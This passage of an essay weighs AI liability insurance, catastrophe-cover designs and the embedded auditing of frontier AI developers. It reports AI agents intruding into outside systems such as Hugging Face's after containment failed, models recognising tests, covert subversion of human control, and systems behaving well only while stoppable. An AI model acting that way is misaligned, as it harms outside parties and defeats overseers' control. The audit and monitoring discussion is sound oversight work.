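In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout turns these effects into a general model. GovAI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative supported the research, and AIUC did not pay for it. The model starts with the efficient level of care, at which another dollar spent on precautions would prevent exactly a dollar of harm. Various distortions then push firms away from that level, including judgment-proofness, competitive pressure, the hope of a government bailout, and overconfidence. Insurance adds moral hazard, while the insurer's efforts to prevent losses push the other way:

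net effect on care = insurer's regulatory effect − moral hazard

When the result is positive, Trout calls it a net regulatory effect. Insurance can have this benefit only if the distortions had already made firms too careless. The solvent, uninsured firm in the example would have bought the safeguard anyway, so insurance could at best leave its behaviour unchanged. Insurance could make the firm with $10 million more careful, but that firm is the least likely to buy insurance.

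Trout's model gives little reason to expect insurance for everyday AI losses to reduce risk much. He finds less potential for small losses and for accidents that hurt a product's own customers, where the market already encourages care, and most everyday AI losses are of this kind. He sees a role for insurers where buyers cannot judge a product's safety and an insurer with its own money at risk can vouch for it. Insurers can also pay for research that benefits a whole industry, as car insurers did with crash tests. The model is qualitative, so it cannot be used to estimate how large these benefits would be.

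### Factory fires and cyberattacks

The factory mutuals of New England are an encouraging precedent. In 1835 Zachariah Allen, a Rhode Island textile mill owner, asked his insurer for a lower premium because he had protected his mill against fire. The insurer refused, so he and other mill owners founded a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. The factory mutuals that followed inspected members' mills, pressed them to install equipment such as sprinklers, and returned unused premiums. Members' fire losses and insurance costs fell.

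In effect, Allen replaced a flat premium with a risk-based one. The loss rate was low partly because the mutuals wanted well-run mills and could turn away the rest. The owners were also protecting their own buildings rather than strangers. Trout still thinks mutuals have the best record of combining financial protection with private oversight, partly because no single policyholder controls the board.

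Cyber insurance is a much less encouraging precedent. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, argue that policymakers should not expect liability and insurance to make AI safe. Part of their evidence comes from the cyber market where, according to CSIS's summary, insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of security. Insurers required little of policyholders and enforced those requirements inconsistently. They also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which arguably financed the criminals. Economists would call this third-party moral hazard, since the insurance encouraged the attackers.

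Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan clients' systems continuously instead of relying on a yearly questionnaire, and insurers have agreed on basic requirements such as multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity at login. He adds that premiums restrain risky activity even when insurers cannot tell careful clients from careless ones, because larger deployments cost more to insure. That is true, but such premiums only discourage use. A firm whose premium depends only on its size has no reason to buy the safeguard (see the flat-premium row of the table).

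Trout and colleagues also report that as ransomware attacks surged, the gap between the best and worst quarters of cyber insurers, measured by claims as a share of premiums, widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020. They see this as a sign that disciplined underwriting leads to fewer and smaller claims. However, there would be some gap even if every insurer were equally careful, and a year with some very large claims could widen it.

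They also cite a survey of German businesses in which cyber losses rose about 70 per cent over four years at insured firms and 250 per cent across the economy. This is more persuasive because it compares insured firms with a wider group. But insurers turn away badly protected firms, so the survey has the same selection problem as the studies of Responsible Care.

Fire insurers could see the hazard they insured against. An inspector could check a sprinkler, and it would still work the following year. AI insurance currently looks more like early cyber insurance than like the factory mutuals, because insurers know much less about their clients. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriters at the London insurance market, surveyed 144 participants in 2025 and concluded that underwriters collected little data on how clients used AI.

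### What insurers covered in 2026

*Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three optional AI exclusions for general liability policies that the Insurance Services Office introduced in January 2026. The office, a subsidiary of the data company Verisk, drafts standard policy wording. The broadest exclusion covers bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. Another covers only personal and advertising injury, and the third covers bodily injury and property damage from a policyholder's products or completed work.

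The main form excludes harm "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines broadly as a trained machine-learning system that can create content or responses (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). The insurer W.R. Berkley went further, proposing to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a client could lose its cover because someone suing it mentioned AI, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm.

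CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026. By April, state regulators had approved over 80 per cent of such requests. Insurers don't have to use an approved exclusion, and AIG, for example, says it has no current plans to use its own. But Verisk confirmed in July that it was drafting further exclusions for AI agents.

CSIS explains the retreat by drawing on *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, a 2025 report for the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's international think tank. Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) judged generative AI against nine standard criteria for an insurable risk, and it failed three. In its discussion, CSIS names these as the largest possible loss, the average loss, and how much less the insurer knows than the client, but its list of key findings has the frequency of losses instead of the average loss.

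Some specialists do sell explicit AI cover:

- AIUC insures clients for up to $50 million and requires them to pass its own standard, AIUC-1.
- Armilla AI, which has backing from Lloyd's syndicates, offers up to $25 million for failures such as false outputs and poor performance.
- Munich Re has sold a policy since 2018 that pays if an AI system falls below an agreed level of accuracy.
- AXA XL adds AI cover to a cyber policy, but only for companies that develop or deploy their own generative models. A business that simply uses ChatGPT does not qualify.

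These limits are small compared with what the largest developers may owe. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Anthropic agreed to pay five times that amount, $1.5 billion, to settle a copyright case. CSIS says the money comes from Anthropic's own balance sheet and mentions no contribution from insurers.

CSIS worries that exclusions will slow the adoption of AI, and for many businesses they probably will. Their effect on safety depends on whether the client could pay for the harm it causes. Under silent cover, the premium is much the same however carefully the client uses AI, because the insurer has not priced the AI risk. Excluding AI therefore restores a solvent client's reason to buy safeguards, and Trout and colleagues agree that exclusions reduce moral hazard. If the client could not pay, the exclusion does little to change its behaviour and may deprive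 victims of the only money they could have collected.

### Two plans for a larger market

Trout and colleagues believe that large businesses could buy billions of dollars of AI agent cover by 2030 if insurers build a shared system with eight parts:

1. a common database of incidents
2. research into faults that could hit many clients at once
3. technical standards
4. consistent policy wording
5. better ways to select clients
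6. prices based on tests of each system
7. continuous monitoring
8. claims handling that finds out what went wrong

An insurer cannot enforce an exclusion for faults in the underlying model without the logs that a good standard would require, and writing such a standard depends on lessons from past claims.

Competition discourages insurers from sharing data, because an insurer with good data can price risks that its rivals cannot. Major cyber insurers formed a data-sharing partnership only in 2021, more than two decades after the first cyber policies. Trout and colleagues argue, however, that AI data goes out of date too quickly to give any insurer a lasting advantage. They also want reinsurers, which insure other insurers, to demand minimum standards, and regulators to set a date for ending silent cover.

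The plan would put less pressure on frontier developers than its scale suggests. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for over 80 per cent of the business market for access to AI models, so a fault in one model could hit thousands of policyholders at once. To protect insurers from so many simultaneous claims, the plan recommends that for now they exclude losses caused by the underlying model. Insurers would then have a reason to make a bank, for example, supervise its AI agent properly, but much less reason to care whether the developer had built a safe model.

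CSIS makes four proposals to government:

- The National Institute of Standards and Technology would run an incident database. Companies could report most incidents anonymously and with some legal protection, as pilots do, but would have to report severe ones in health care and critical infrastructure.
- State insurance regulators and federal agencies would recommend how broad exclusions should be, map the gaps they leave, and set a deadline for insurers to say whether each type of policy covers AI. Lloyd's imposed a similar rule for cyber risks from 2020.
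- Congress would prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic losses, to sit above what insurers and the AI industry can pay.
- Governments would license independent verification organisations, private bodies that check AI systems against set safety outcomes. This is Fathom's idea.

CSIS also reports an objection from insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI are exaggerated. They note that existing policies already cover some AI claims, and they expect a specialist market to grow as one did for cyber insurance. That may well happen, but the cyber insurance market grew for years without improving security much, so growth alone would not show that insurers were making AI safer.

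The case for the incident database is the strongest. Trout and colleagues want it, and so do Schwarcz and Wolff, even though they doubt that insurers will make AI safer. Schwarcz and Wolff would have regulators require standardised reporting. The database would help an insurer estimate whether the yearly chance of a loss is closer to 2 per cent or 0.2 per cent, but the insurer would still have to find out separately whether a particular client had installed the safeguard. Without knowing this, it cannot offer the discount that makes the safeguard worth buying.

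## Insuring an AI catastrophe

Insurers that cover everyday AI losses know too little about their clients, and they would also have too little money to cover a catastrophe. If an AI system caused $5 trillion of damage, a developer worth $200 billion could pay 4 per cent of that by selling everything it owned, and a $2 billion insurance policy would pay 0.04 per cent.

The same fractions limit what the developer and the insurer gain from prevention. A safeguard that cuts the yearly chance of this disaster by 0.1 percentage points prevents $5 billion of expected harm, but saves the developer only $200 million and the insurer $2 million. The insurer might therefore spend $1 million on inspecting the developer, but it would not spend $10 million, however much the inspection benefited everyone else.

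Some developers may be worth far more than $200 billion. Beinsure's *Anthropic IPO filing reveals $16.3 bn revenue* (2026) mentions a possible $2 trillion valuation for Anthropic when its shares are listed, which on paper would cover 40 per cent of the loss. But much of that value depends on investors expecting future profits, and they would stop expecting them if the company caused a catastrophe. Cash is a better guide to what victims could collect. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's cash at about $131 billion, or 2.6 per cent of the loss.

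### Why ordinary cover runs out

Insurers usually set prices from records of similar losses, and no such record exists for AI catastrophes. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) gives this as one of two reasons the market cannot cover them. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, replies that insurers covered satellite launches before any satellite had a loss history, and nuclear reactors before any had melted down. Weil seems right that missing data makes cover expensive but not impossible, because an insurer needs only a price at which it is willing to sell, and can charge more when it has little evidence.

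Losses that hit many clients at once are harder to insure. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 clients, each with a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million in a year. It expects to pay $100 million. If the losses are independent, the total will almost always fall between $70 million and $130 million. If every client relies on the same AI model and the danger is a fault in that model, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The average is the same, but the insurer now needs access to $10 billion instead of $130 million. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, quoted in *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, said insurers cannot afford a mistake by an AI provider that becomes a "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

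The remaining obstacle is the size of the loss. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a preliminary prospectus filed on 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that one insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe AI incident (reported in EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). It added that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (quoted in Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). Companies list many risks in a prospectus, partly because investors can sue over omissions, so the warning is weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely. It is better evidence about the limits of insurance, because Anthropic buys insurance itself.

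Some AI companies have considered insuring themselves by setting aside investors' money, according to EconoFact. A company that does this still has its own assets at stake, but no outside insurer inspects it.

### The Price-Anderson Act

The United States has dealt with a similar problem since 1957, when the Price-Anderson Act set out who pays after an accident at a nuclear power plant. For large reactors, the money comes in this order:

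1. **The plant's own insurance.** The owner must buy $500 million of liability cover for each site. A pool of insurance companies, American Nuclear Insurers, provides it. NRC figures put the average premium in 2025 at about $1.1 million for a site with one reactor.
2. **Every other owner.** If the harm exceeds $500 million, each reactor in the scheme owes up to $158 million, wherever the accident happened. This is a retrospective premium, because owners pay it only after an accident. The Congressional Research Service (2025) multiplies it by 95 reactors to get $15.0 billion, which makes $15.5 billion with the first layer.
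3. **A surcharge.** If a court finds that claims may exceed this sum, each reactor can owe another 5 per cent, or $7.9 million. The total is then about $16.3 billion.
4. **Congress, perhaps.** The owners' liability stops there. Further compensation would need congressional approval, and the Act does not specify where the money would come from, as Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2018) points out.

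The Act also channels liability towards the plant's owner. A victim can sue the maker of a faulty valve, but the owner's cover pays on the manufacturer's behalf. Victims can therefore collect without working out which of many suppliers was at fault, and suppliers do not each need their own policy against the same accident. However, the manufacturer has less reason to make a better valve.

### Safety measure or subsidy

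In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) regards the arrangement as a success and uses it to argue that insurers of AI catastrophes would model risks, monitor developers, advise on prevention and lobby for stricter regulation. The pool has $500 million at stake at each site, which gives it a reason to inspect. The retrospective premium gives every owner a reason to care about other owners' reactors, which may have strengthened the peer pressure at INPO.

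The sums involved are too small to change many decisions about how to run a nuclear plant, though. If good engineering reports cut a $1.1 million premium by 40 per cent, the owner would save $440,000 a year, less than a twentieth of the cost of one emergency shutdown. If an accident big enough to use up the second layer happened once in a thousand years, the retrospective premium would cost an owner an average of $158,000 a year per reactor. If the insurers did improve safety, they probably did so mainly through inspections and the threat of withdrawing cover.

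Critics see the cap as a subsidy. EBSCO summarises their complaints that the Act protects plants even in cases of negligence or misconduct, and that a large accident would cost much more than the fund holds. For an accident bigger than the fund, the yearly value of the cap to a reactor's owner is roughly

p × (H − cap)

where p is the yearly chance of the accident and H is the harm. One US government exercise modelled an attack on nuclear plants that caused losses above $240 billion, about 15 times the fund. If each reactor had a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing a loss that size, the cap would relieve its owner of about $2.2 million a year in expected liability, twice the average premium for the first layer. The probability is invented, and the formula overstates the subsidy because no utility could pay $240 billion. Without a cap, bankruptcy would have limited the bill.

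There is good evidence that the law was meant to subsidize nuclear power. The NRC, which regulates the reactors, says in *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* that the cap helped encourage private investment in the industry. It is much harder to tell whether insurers made reactors safer, because every large commercial reactor has the same cover, the same federal regulator and INPO's inspections. A law for AI could adopt the pooled fund without the cap, so that developers would help pay for one another's accidents but have no fixed limit on their liability.

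### Terrorism insurance

After the September 2001 attacks, Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which created a federal backstop for terrorism insurance. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) explain how it shares the cost. Certain insurers must offer terrorism cover to businesses and pay the first part of any claims, up to a percentage of their premiums. After an extreme attack, the federal government pays most of the rest. It must recover much or all of its spending through surcharges on later premiums, unless total losses pass a threshold set by law. The programme covers losses only up to $100 billion a year.

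A government backstop suits terrorism insurance better than AI insurance because it would do more to weaken a frontier developer's incentive to prevent a disaster. The developer has a great deal of influence over whether its model causes one, while a business that buys terrorism cover is a potential victim with little influence over whether anyone attacks it.

Carpenter and colleagues are more interested in the programme's annual "data call", in which the Treasury describes an imaginary attack and insurers estimate what they would have to pay. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. They want a similar exercise for AI. It would be cheap, since the whole programme costs between $4 million and $7 million a year to run, and insurers already know how to estimate damage to power grids, ports and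 hospitals. But the exercise would only estimate how much a given disaster would cost. An insurer would still need to know how likely the disaster is and how much a safeguard reduces that likelihood.

### Five designs for AI

| Design | Who pays | What somebody monitors | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised mutual | The largest developers, through premiums and the mutual's capital | Each member's management of catastrophic risk | Everyday losses, and catastrophes above the policy limit |
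| Compulsory insurance, with punitive damages for near misses | Developers pay premiums and punitive damages. Insurers pay claims. | Training runs, evaluations, security and deployment | Losses beyond the insurers' capital |
| Shared residual liability | All frontier developers, after a catastrophe at any one of them | Rivals' conduct, if they will reveal it | Losses beyond the industry's combined assets |
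| Three-tier reinsurance | Insurers, then the AI industry, then taxpayers | Clients, through the insurers in the lowest tier | Losses above the government's limit |
| Catastrophe bonds | Developers pay interest. Investors lose their money in a disaster. | A public index of each developer's safety practices | Losses beyond the collateral or outside the agreed trigger |

**A specialised mutual.** In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout proposes requiring only a few major developers to buy insurance, and only for the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. He warns against making AI companies insure every kind of harm up to a low limit. A single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, would cover all the developers. If several insurers competed, the one that most underestimated the risk would offer the lowest price and win the client (the winner's curse). A single insurer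 would avoid this and keep more of the benefit of any safety research it funded. Trout would also ban pure captives, which are insurers owned by the one company they cover, because a developer would then be assessing its own risk.

Trout's 2024 paper proposes making developers' liability strict, so that they pay whether or not they were careless, and exclusive, so that nobody else pays. The proposal would also limit that liability, which could give developers the same subsidy that critics say nuclear power receives.

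In an AI mutual with five members, three careless developers could outvote two careful ones. The factory mutuals had many owners, and a badly run mill that they turned away could look for insurance elsewhere. But if the law required AI developers to have cover and only the mutual sold it, a refusal would stop a developer from operating. That would be the strongest power any private actor has over AI, but the people using it would answer to the developer's competitors, who might use it too readily against a rival or never use it for fear of retaliation. The mutual's capital would also come from AI companies, which would be short of money immediately after an AI catastrophe. The mutual would therefore need outside directors and reinsurance.

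Weil would require developers to buy liability insurance from ordinary insurers. These insurers would take over the checking that other proposals give to verifiers chosen and paid by the developer. The government would set the minimum cover and ensure that insurers could pay claims. Policies would last a year and apply to the whole company. A new frontier training run, the release of a model's weights or an unexpected capability would prompt the insurer to reassess the developer. Insurers would also have to disclose their risk assessments and would be liable for false ones.

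He accepts that this works only for harms that private capital can pay for. An insurer that would go bankrupt in a catastrophe has no more reason than a paid auditor to price it properly. To reach larger harms, he wants courts to award punitive damages when a developer nearly causes one. To make a developer face the full expected harm, the award for each near miss would have to be about

damages = H × (chance of catastrophe ÷ chance of near miss)

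If one catastrophe happens for every 1,000 near misses, a $5 trillion disaster implies damages of $5 billion for each near miss. The $200 billion developer could pay that, but it could not pay for the catastrophe itself. Weil's proposal is therefore the only one of the five that charges developers for harm too large for anyone to compensate.

Weil's plan depends heavily on the estimate of 1,000. If a court's estimate is wrong by a factor of ten, a $5 billion award should have been $500 million or $50 billion. Developers would also have a strong reason not to look for near misses. Anthropic found its models' intrusions into outside systems by searching its own test records, and a company facing a $5 billion penalty for each discovery might not search. The plan therefore needs compulsory incident reporting, with investigators who can check the developer's logs. Some states, including California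 and New York, do not let insurers pay punitive damages. In those states the penalty would fall on the developer alone, and insurers would have little reason to include near misses in the premium.

**Shared residual liability**, which Weil also supports, is modelled on the retrospective premium in nuclear power. If one developer causes more harm than it can pay for, the other frontier developers pay a share of the rest. Five developers worth $200 billion each could together pay $1 trillion, or 20 per cent of the $5 trillion loss.

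The developer that causes the disaster loses everything it owns with or without the scheme, so its own incentive hardly changes. Under the scheme, though, each of its rivals could also lose up to $200 billion. They understand the technology better than any insurer and might insist on common rules. But they would need to see one another's unreleased models and security failures, which competitors are reluctant to reveal, and competition law could restrict what they may agree to. A reactor's owner owes $158 million for somebody else's accident, whereas a careful AI developer could lose its whole business through a rival's mistake. If it expects that to happen, it has less to gain from being careful itself.

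**Three-tier reinsurance.** Under the federal backstop that CSIS proposes, losses would fall first on insurers, then on developers, then on the government. Suppose insurers pay the first $2 billion, five developers contribute $10 billion each, and the government adds $100 billion, the terrorism programme's limit. Victims would receive $152 billion, about 3 per cent of the $5 trillion loss. Congress could set a higher limit, but developers and their insurers would then have less reason to prevent a catastrophe, unless the government charged for the extra cover in advance at prices that reflected each developer's safety. The terrorism programme imposes its surcharges after a loss, on commercial policyholders generally, however careful they were.

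AI developers could use catastrophe bonds, which reinsurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. A developer would set up a separate company to sell the bonds and hold the proceeds as collateral. The developer would pay investors interest each year, and they would get their money back at the end unless a defined catastrophe happened first, in which case the collateral would pay for the harm. The trigger could be a court judgment, which is accurate but slow, or a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to more than a set amount of resources. It could also be based on total AI losses across the industry, but this would spread the cost of one developer's failure among all developers.

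The proposal in AI Frontiers would tie each developer's interest rate to a "Catastrophic Risk Index", built from independent assessments of its safety. It assumes that investors expect to lose 2 per cent of their money each year and want four to six times that amount as compensation for the risk:

interest rate = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

If five developers each paid $10 million a year, their payments would support between $350 million and $500 million of collateral. With $500 million, the bonds would cover 0.01 per cent of the $5 trillion loss. According to AI Frontiers, the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years, which would still cover at most 0.1 per cent of the loss.

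The effect on safety would be small at first too. If a developer with $100 million of collateral improved its practices enough to cut its rate by four percentage points, it would save $4 million a year. Frontier developers already spend hundreds of millions a year on safety research and compliance. Bonds might be more useful as a source of information. AI Frontiers suggests that if nobody buys them at plausible prices, the risk may be higher than developers or regulators assumed. But investors might also stay away because they did not understand the trigger, or because AI shares would probably crash when the bonds paid out.

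### Whether insurable precautions prevent the worst

None of these designs could pay for more than a fraction of a $5 trillion loss, and compensation would be meaningless after human extinction. Supporters therefore also argue that the designs could make a catastrophe less likely. Weil argues that security against model theft, containment during tests and close monitoring of AI agents reduce both insurable losses and the most serious risks. An article in AI Frontiers similarly predicts that index-linked bonds would make extinction-level scenarios less likely.

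Weil's example is the 2026 breach in which OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's systems. Safeguards had been weakened and containment failed, and he argues that the worst scenarios would involve the same failures. An insurer liable for Hugging Face's losses would have had good reason to ask for stronger containment, which would also help against a more capable system trying to escape. The argument is convincing for precautions of this kind.

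But an insurer would choose precautions by how much they reduce its claims. Suppose it can require one of two safeguards that cost the same. One prevents $10 million a year of ordinary claims. The other halves a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of the $5 trillion disaster. That reduces society's expected losses by $2.5 billion a year, but reduces the insurer's by only $1 million if its policy is limited to $2 billion. The insurer will require the first safeguard unless the second also prevents more than $9 million a year of ordinary claims, as better containment might.

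Other precautions have no such side benefit. Removing a model's knowledge of how to make a biological weapon may prevent no claims until someone tries to make one. A system that behaved well only while people could stop it would have an excellent claims record during that time, so its developer's premiums would fall as the danger grew. Insurers would pay no claims after human extinction, because no claimants or courts would be left. The designers of a bond index could give weight to these dangers, but investors would care only about what triggers a payout.

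Responsible Care is a rough historical test. Its members had a better record on accidents, which damaged their own plants, than on pollution, which mostly harmed their neighbours. Insurers might do better because they would pay for some of the harm to outsiders, but only up to the policy limit. Weil himself wants public oversight of the risks that premiums do not price, and Trout does not see insurance as a substitute for regulation.

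## Auditing a frontier AI developer

Insurers, investors and customers usually have to rely on a frontier AI developer's own claims about whether its safeguards work. In an audit, outsiders examine confidential evidence and publish their conclusions. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines auditing as an independent check of a developer's safety and security claims, combined with an evaluation of how well its systems and procedures meet relevant standards.

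An evaluation measures how something performs. The June progress report from METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, describes eight open-ended challenges for AI agents, from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. Verification checks a specific statement, such as that a company monitors all internal use of its models. Even a perfect hacking test would not show whether that statement is true. An audit uses both methods and ends in a published opinion about the company.

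Auditors first decide which claims to check and how much of the company to examine. They then obtain access, run tests, interview staff, weigh the evidence, publish a report, and later check how the company responded. Developers and outside assessors tried out most of these steps in 2026.

### How much confidence an audit can support

*Frontier AI Auditing* grades audits by AI Assurance Level (AAL). The levels run from time-limited checks of a particular system to continuous verification that could withstand deliberate deception, with auditors having more access and relying less on trust at each higher level.

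| Level | Access and scope | Resistance to deception | Advice in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Some non-public information, mainly about a particular system | Low. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. | Baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and risks across the company | Moderate. Auditors depend less on the company's statements. | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
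| AAL-3 | A still wider range of systems, processes and risks | High. Auditors take few assumptions for granted. | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The full range, with continuous checking | Auditors can rule out any deception large enough to matter. | Not yet feasible |

Some contributors to the proposal work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which now assess frontier developers and would benefit from more demand for audits. But the proposal does not rate their existing work highly, since it treats AAL-1 as the best that anyone had achieved by January 2026.

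### Choosing the claims and the scope

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives auditors many claims to check. Its section on misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) rests on eight main claims. Two of these are that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will check four claims at OpenAI about subversion, meaning covert resistance to human control. The claims, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), are that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Auditors could prove any of these claims false, which they could not do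 with a promise to develop AI responsibly.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building the whole assessment around verifying or falsifying such claims. But a company may leave out the claims it cannot support, so *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors set their own criteria and widen the scope when they find something new.

Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three objections to this practice. Some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Safety also depends heavily on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Apollo points out that tests of a finished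 model could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, because it happened much earlier in development.

METR had already tried a broader approach in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and described how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public one after the companies had approved which confidential details it could disclose. It intends to repeat the exercise periodically instead of waiting for new model releases.

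A full audit would also cover misuse, the security of the company's data and models, and social harms such as addiction to AI. OpenAI's current assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, so a clean result would be little evidence that its models are safe from theft.

### Getting inside

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators "employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a six-person METR team had started. The team can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that its members have company equipment and a workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs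 indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto METR's conclusions.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise in September. On 16 November the company named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.

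| Assessor | Work and access | Limits on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access assess the company's risks. | Anthropic can require redactions but has no veto. |
| METR at OpenAI | METR searches the company's largest reinforcement learning run for misaligned behaviour. It sets its own priorities within agreed limits. | OpenAI can redact confidential information. |
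| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people spend four months looking for subversion, using selected models, training data and monitoring records. | OpenAI can request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A team spends six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, with access to a handful of models and their raw reasoning. | OpenAI can request redactions. Transluce cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI uses. |
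| Goodfire at OpenAI | Researchers analyse models' internal workings during training. | Goodfire plans to publish findings, but works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's September principles include time to fix problems before the public hears of them. A delay is sensible for a security hole that attackers could exploit, but harder to justify for a finding about whether a model is safe to release, because that finding may be useless once the model is out.

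None of the published terms gives OpenAI a general veto, but the restriction on Transluce works as one for internal-only models, where Apollo expects some of the most severe risks to arise. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and it decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

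In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale complains that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and its choice of partners but concludes that it does not fulfil Altman's promise, and he is clearly right on the published terms. OpenAI could still fulfil the promise later, and it has agreed with Transluce to aim for a broader assessment in early 2027.

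Developers have a legitimate reason to limit access, because each organisation with access is another target for thieves. METR disclosed that in 2026 attackers stole one of the keys it used to access public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they got nothing sensitive. Auditors reduce this risk when they work on the developer's premises and equipment, as METR and Transluce do.

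### Tests and interviews

Auditors can test the model, the safeguards around it, or both. In the reinforcement learning run at OpenAI, METR will sample checkpoints (saved versions of the model) and records of what the model did, looking for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. METR has also stress-tested OpenAI's monitors, which matters because a monitor that has raised no alarms may be bad at detecting misbehaviour.

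Preparing for an outside audit sometimes uncovers more than the audit's tests do. Anthropic originally used an AI agent to search its test transcripts for intrusions into outside systems, but the agent missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff came across that set in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident in it. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. METR's request for evidence had improved Anthropic's knowledge of its own models before METR tested anything. This is one of the clearest examples so far of outside scrutiny changing what a frontier developer did.

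Interviews help auditors find undocumented problems and learn whether staff follow the written procedures. METR used staff interviews, internal documents and written answers for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Von Arx told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots".

Apollo's terms make it difficult to talk to OpenAI's employees. Apollo can talk freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance, and must involve the company before any substantive conversation with others. It also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This rule prevents a casual remark from becoming a published finding, but it also lets OpenAI hold back awkward testimony. Apollo may still disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Even without these terms, employees may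 be cautious because OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October. The researchers dispute their dismissal.

### METR's October review

METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report shows that the reasons for a verdict can matter a great deal. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of mid-July 2026. METR published its assessment on 20 October as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

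The review predates the embedded team's access. METR worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's own risk report, so the review falls well short of AAL-2. METR itself calls it "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. METR made small changes after hearing from Anthropic but did not alter its conclusions.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on their alignment training or the safeguards around them. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

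A simple formula shows why this matters:

risk = M × C × S

Suppose the chance that a model is dangerously misaligned (M) is 10 per cent, the chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe if nobody stopped it (C) is 1 per cent, and the chance that safeguards fail to stop it (S) is 50 per cent. Multiplying these gives a risk of 0.05 per cent. If the next model has the same M and S but a C of 50 per cent, the risk is 2.5 per cent, fifty times as high. These numbers are invented, but METR's agreement rested mainly on a low C, and developers are working hard to make their models more capable.

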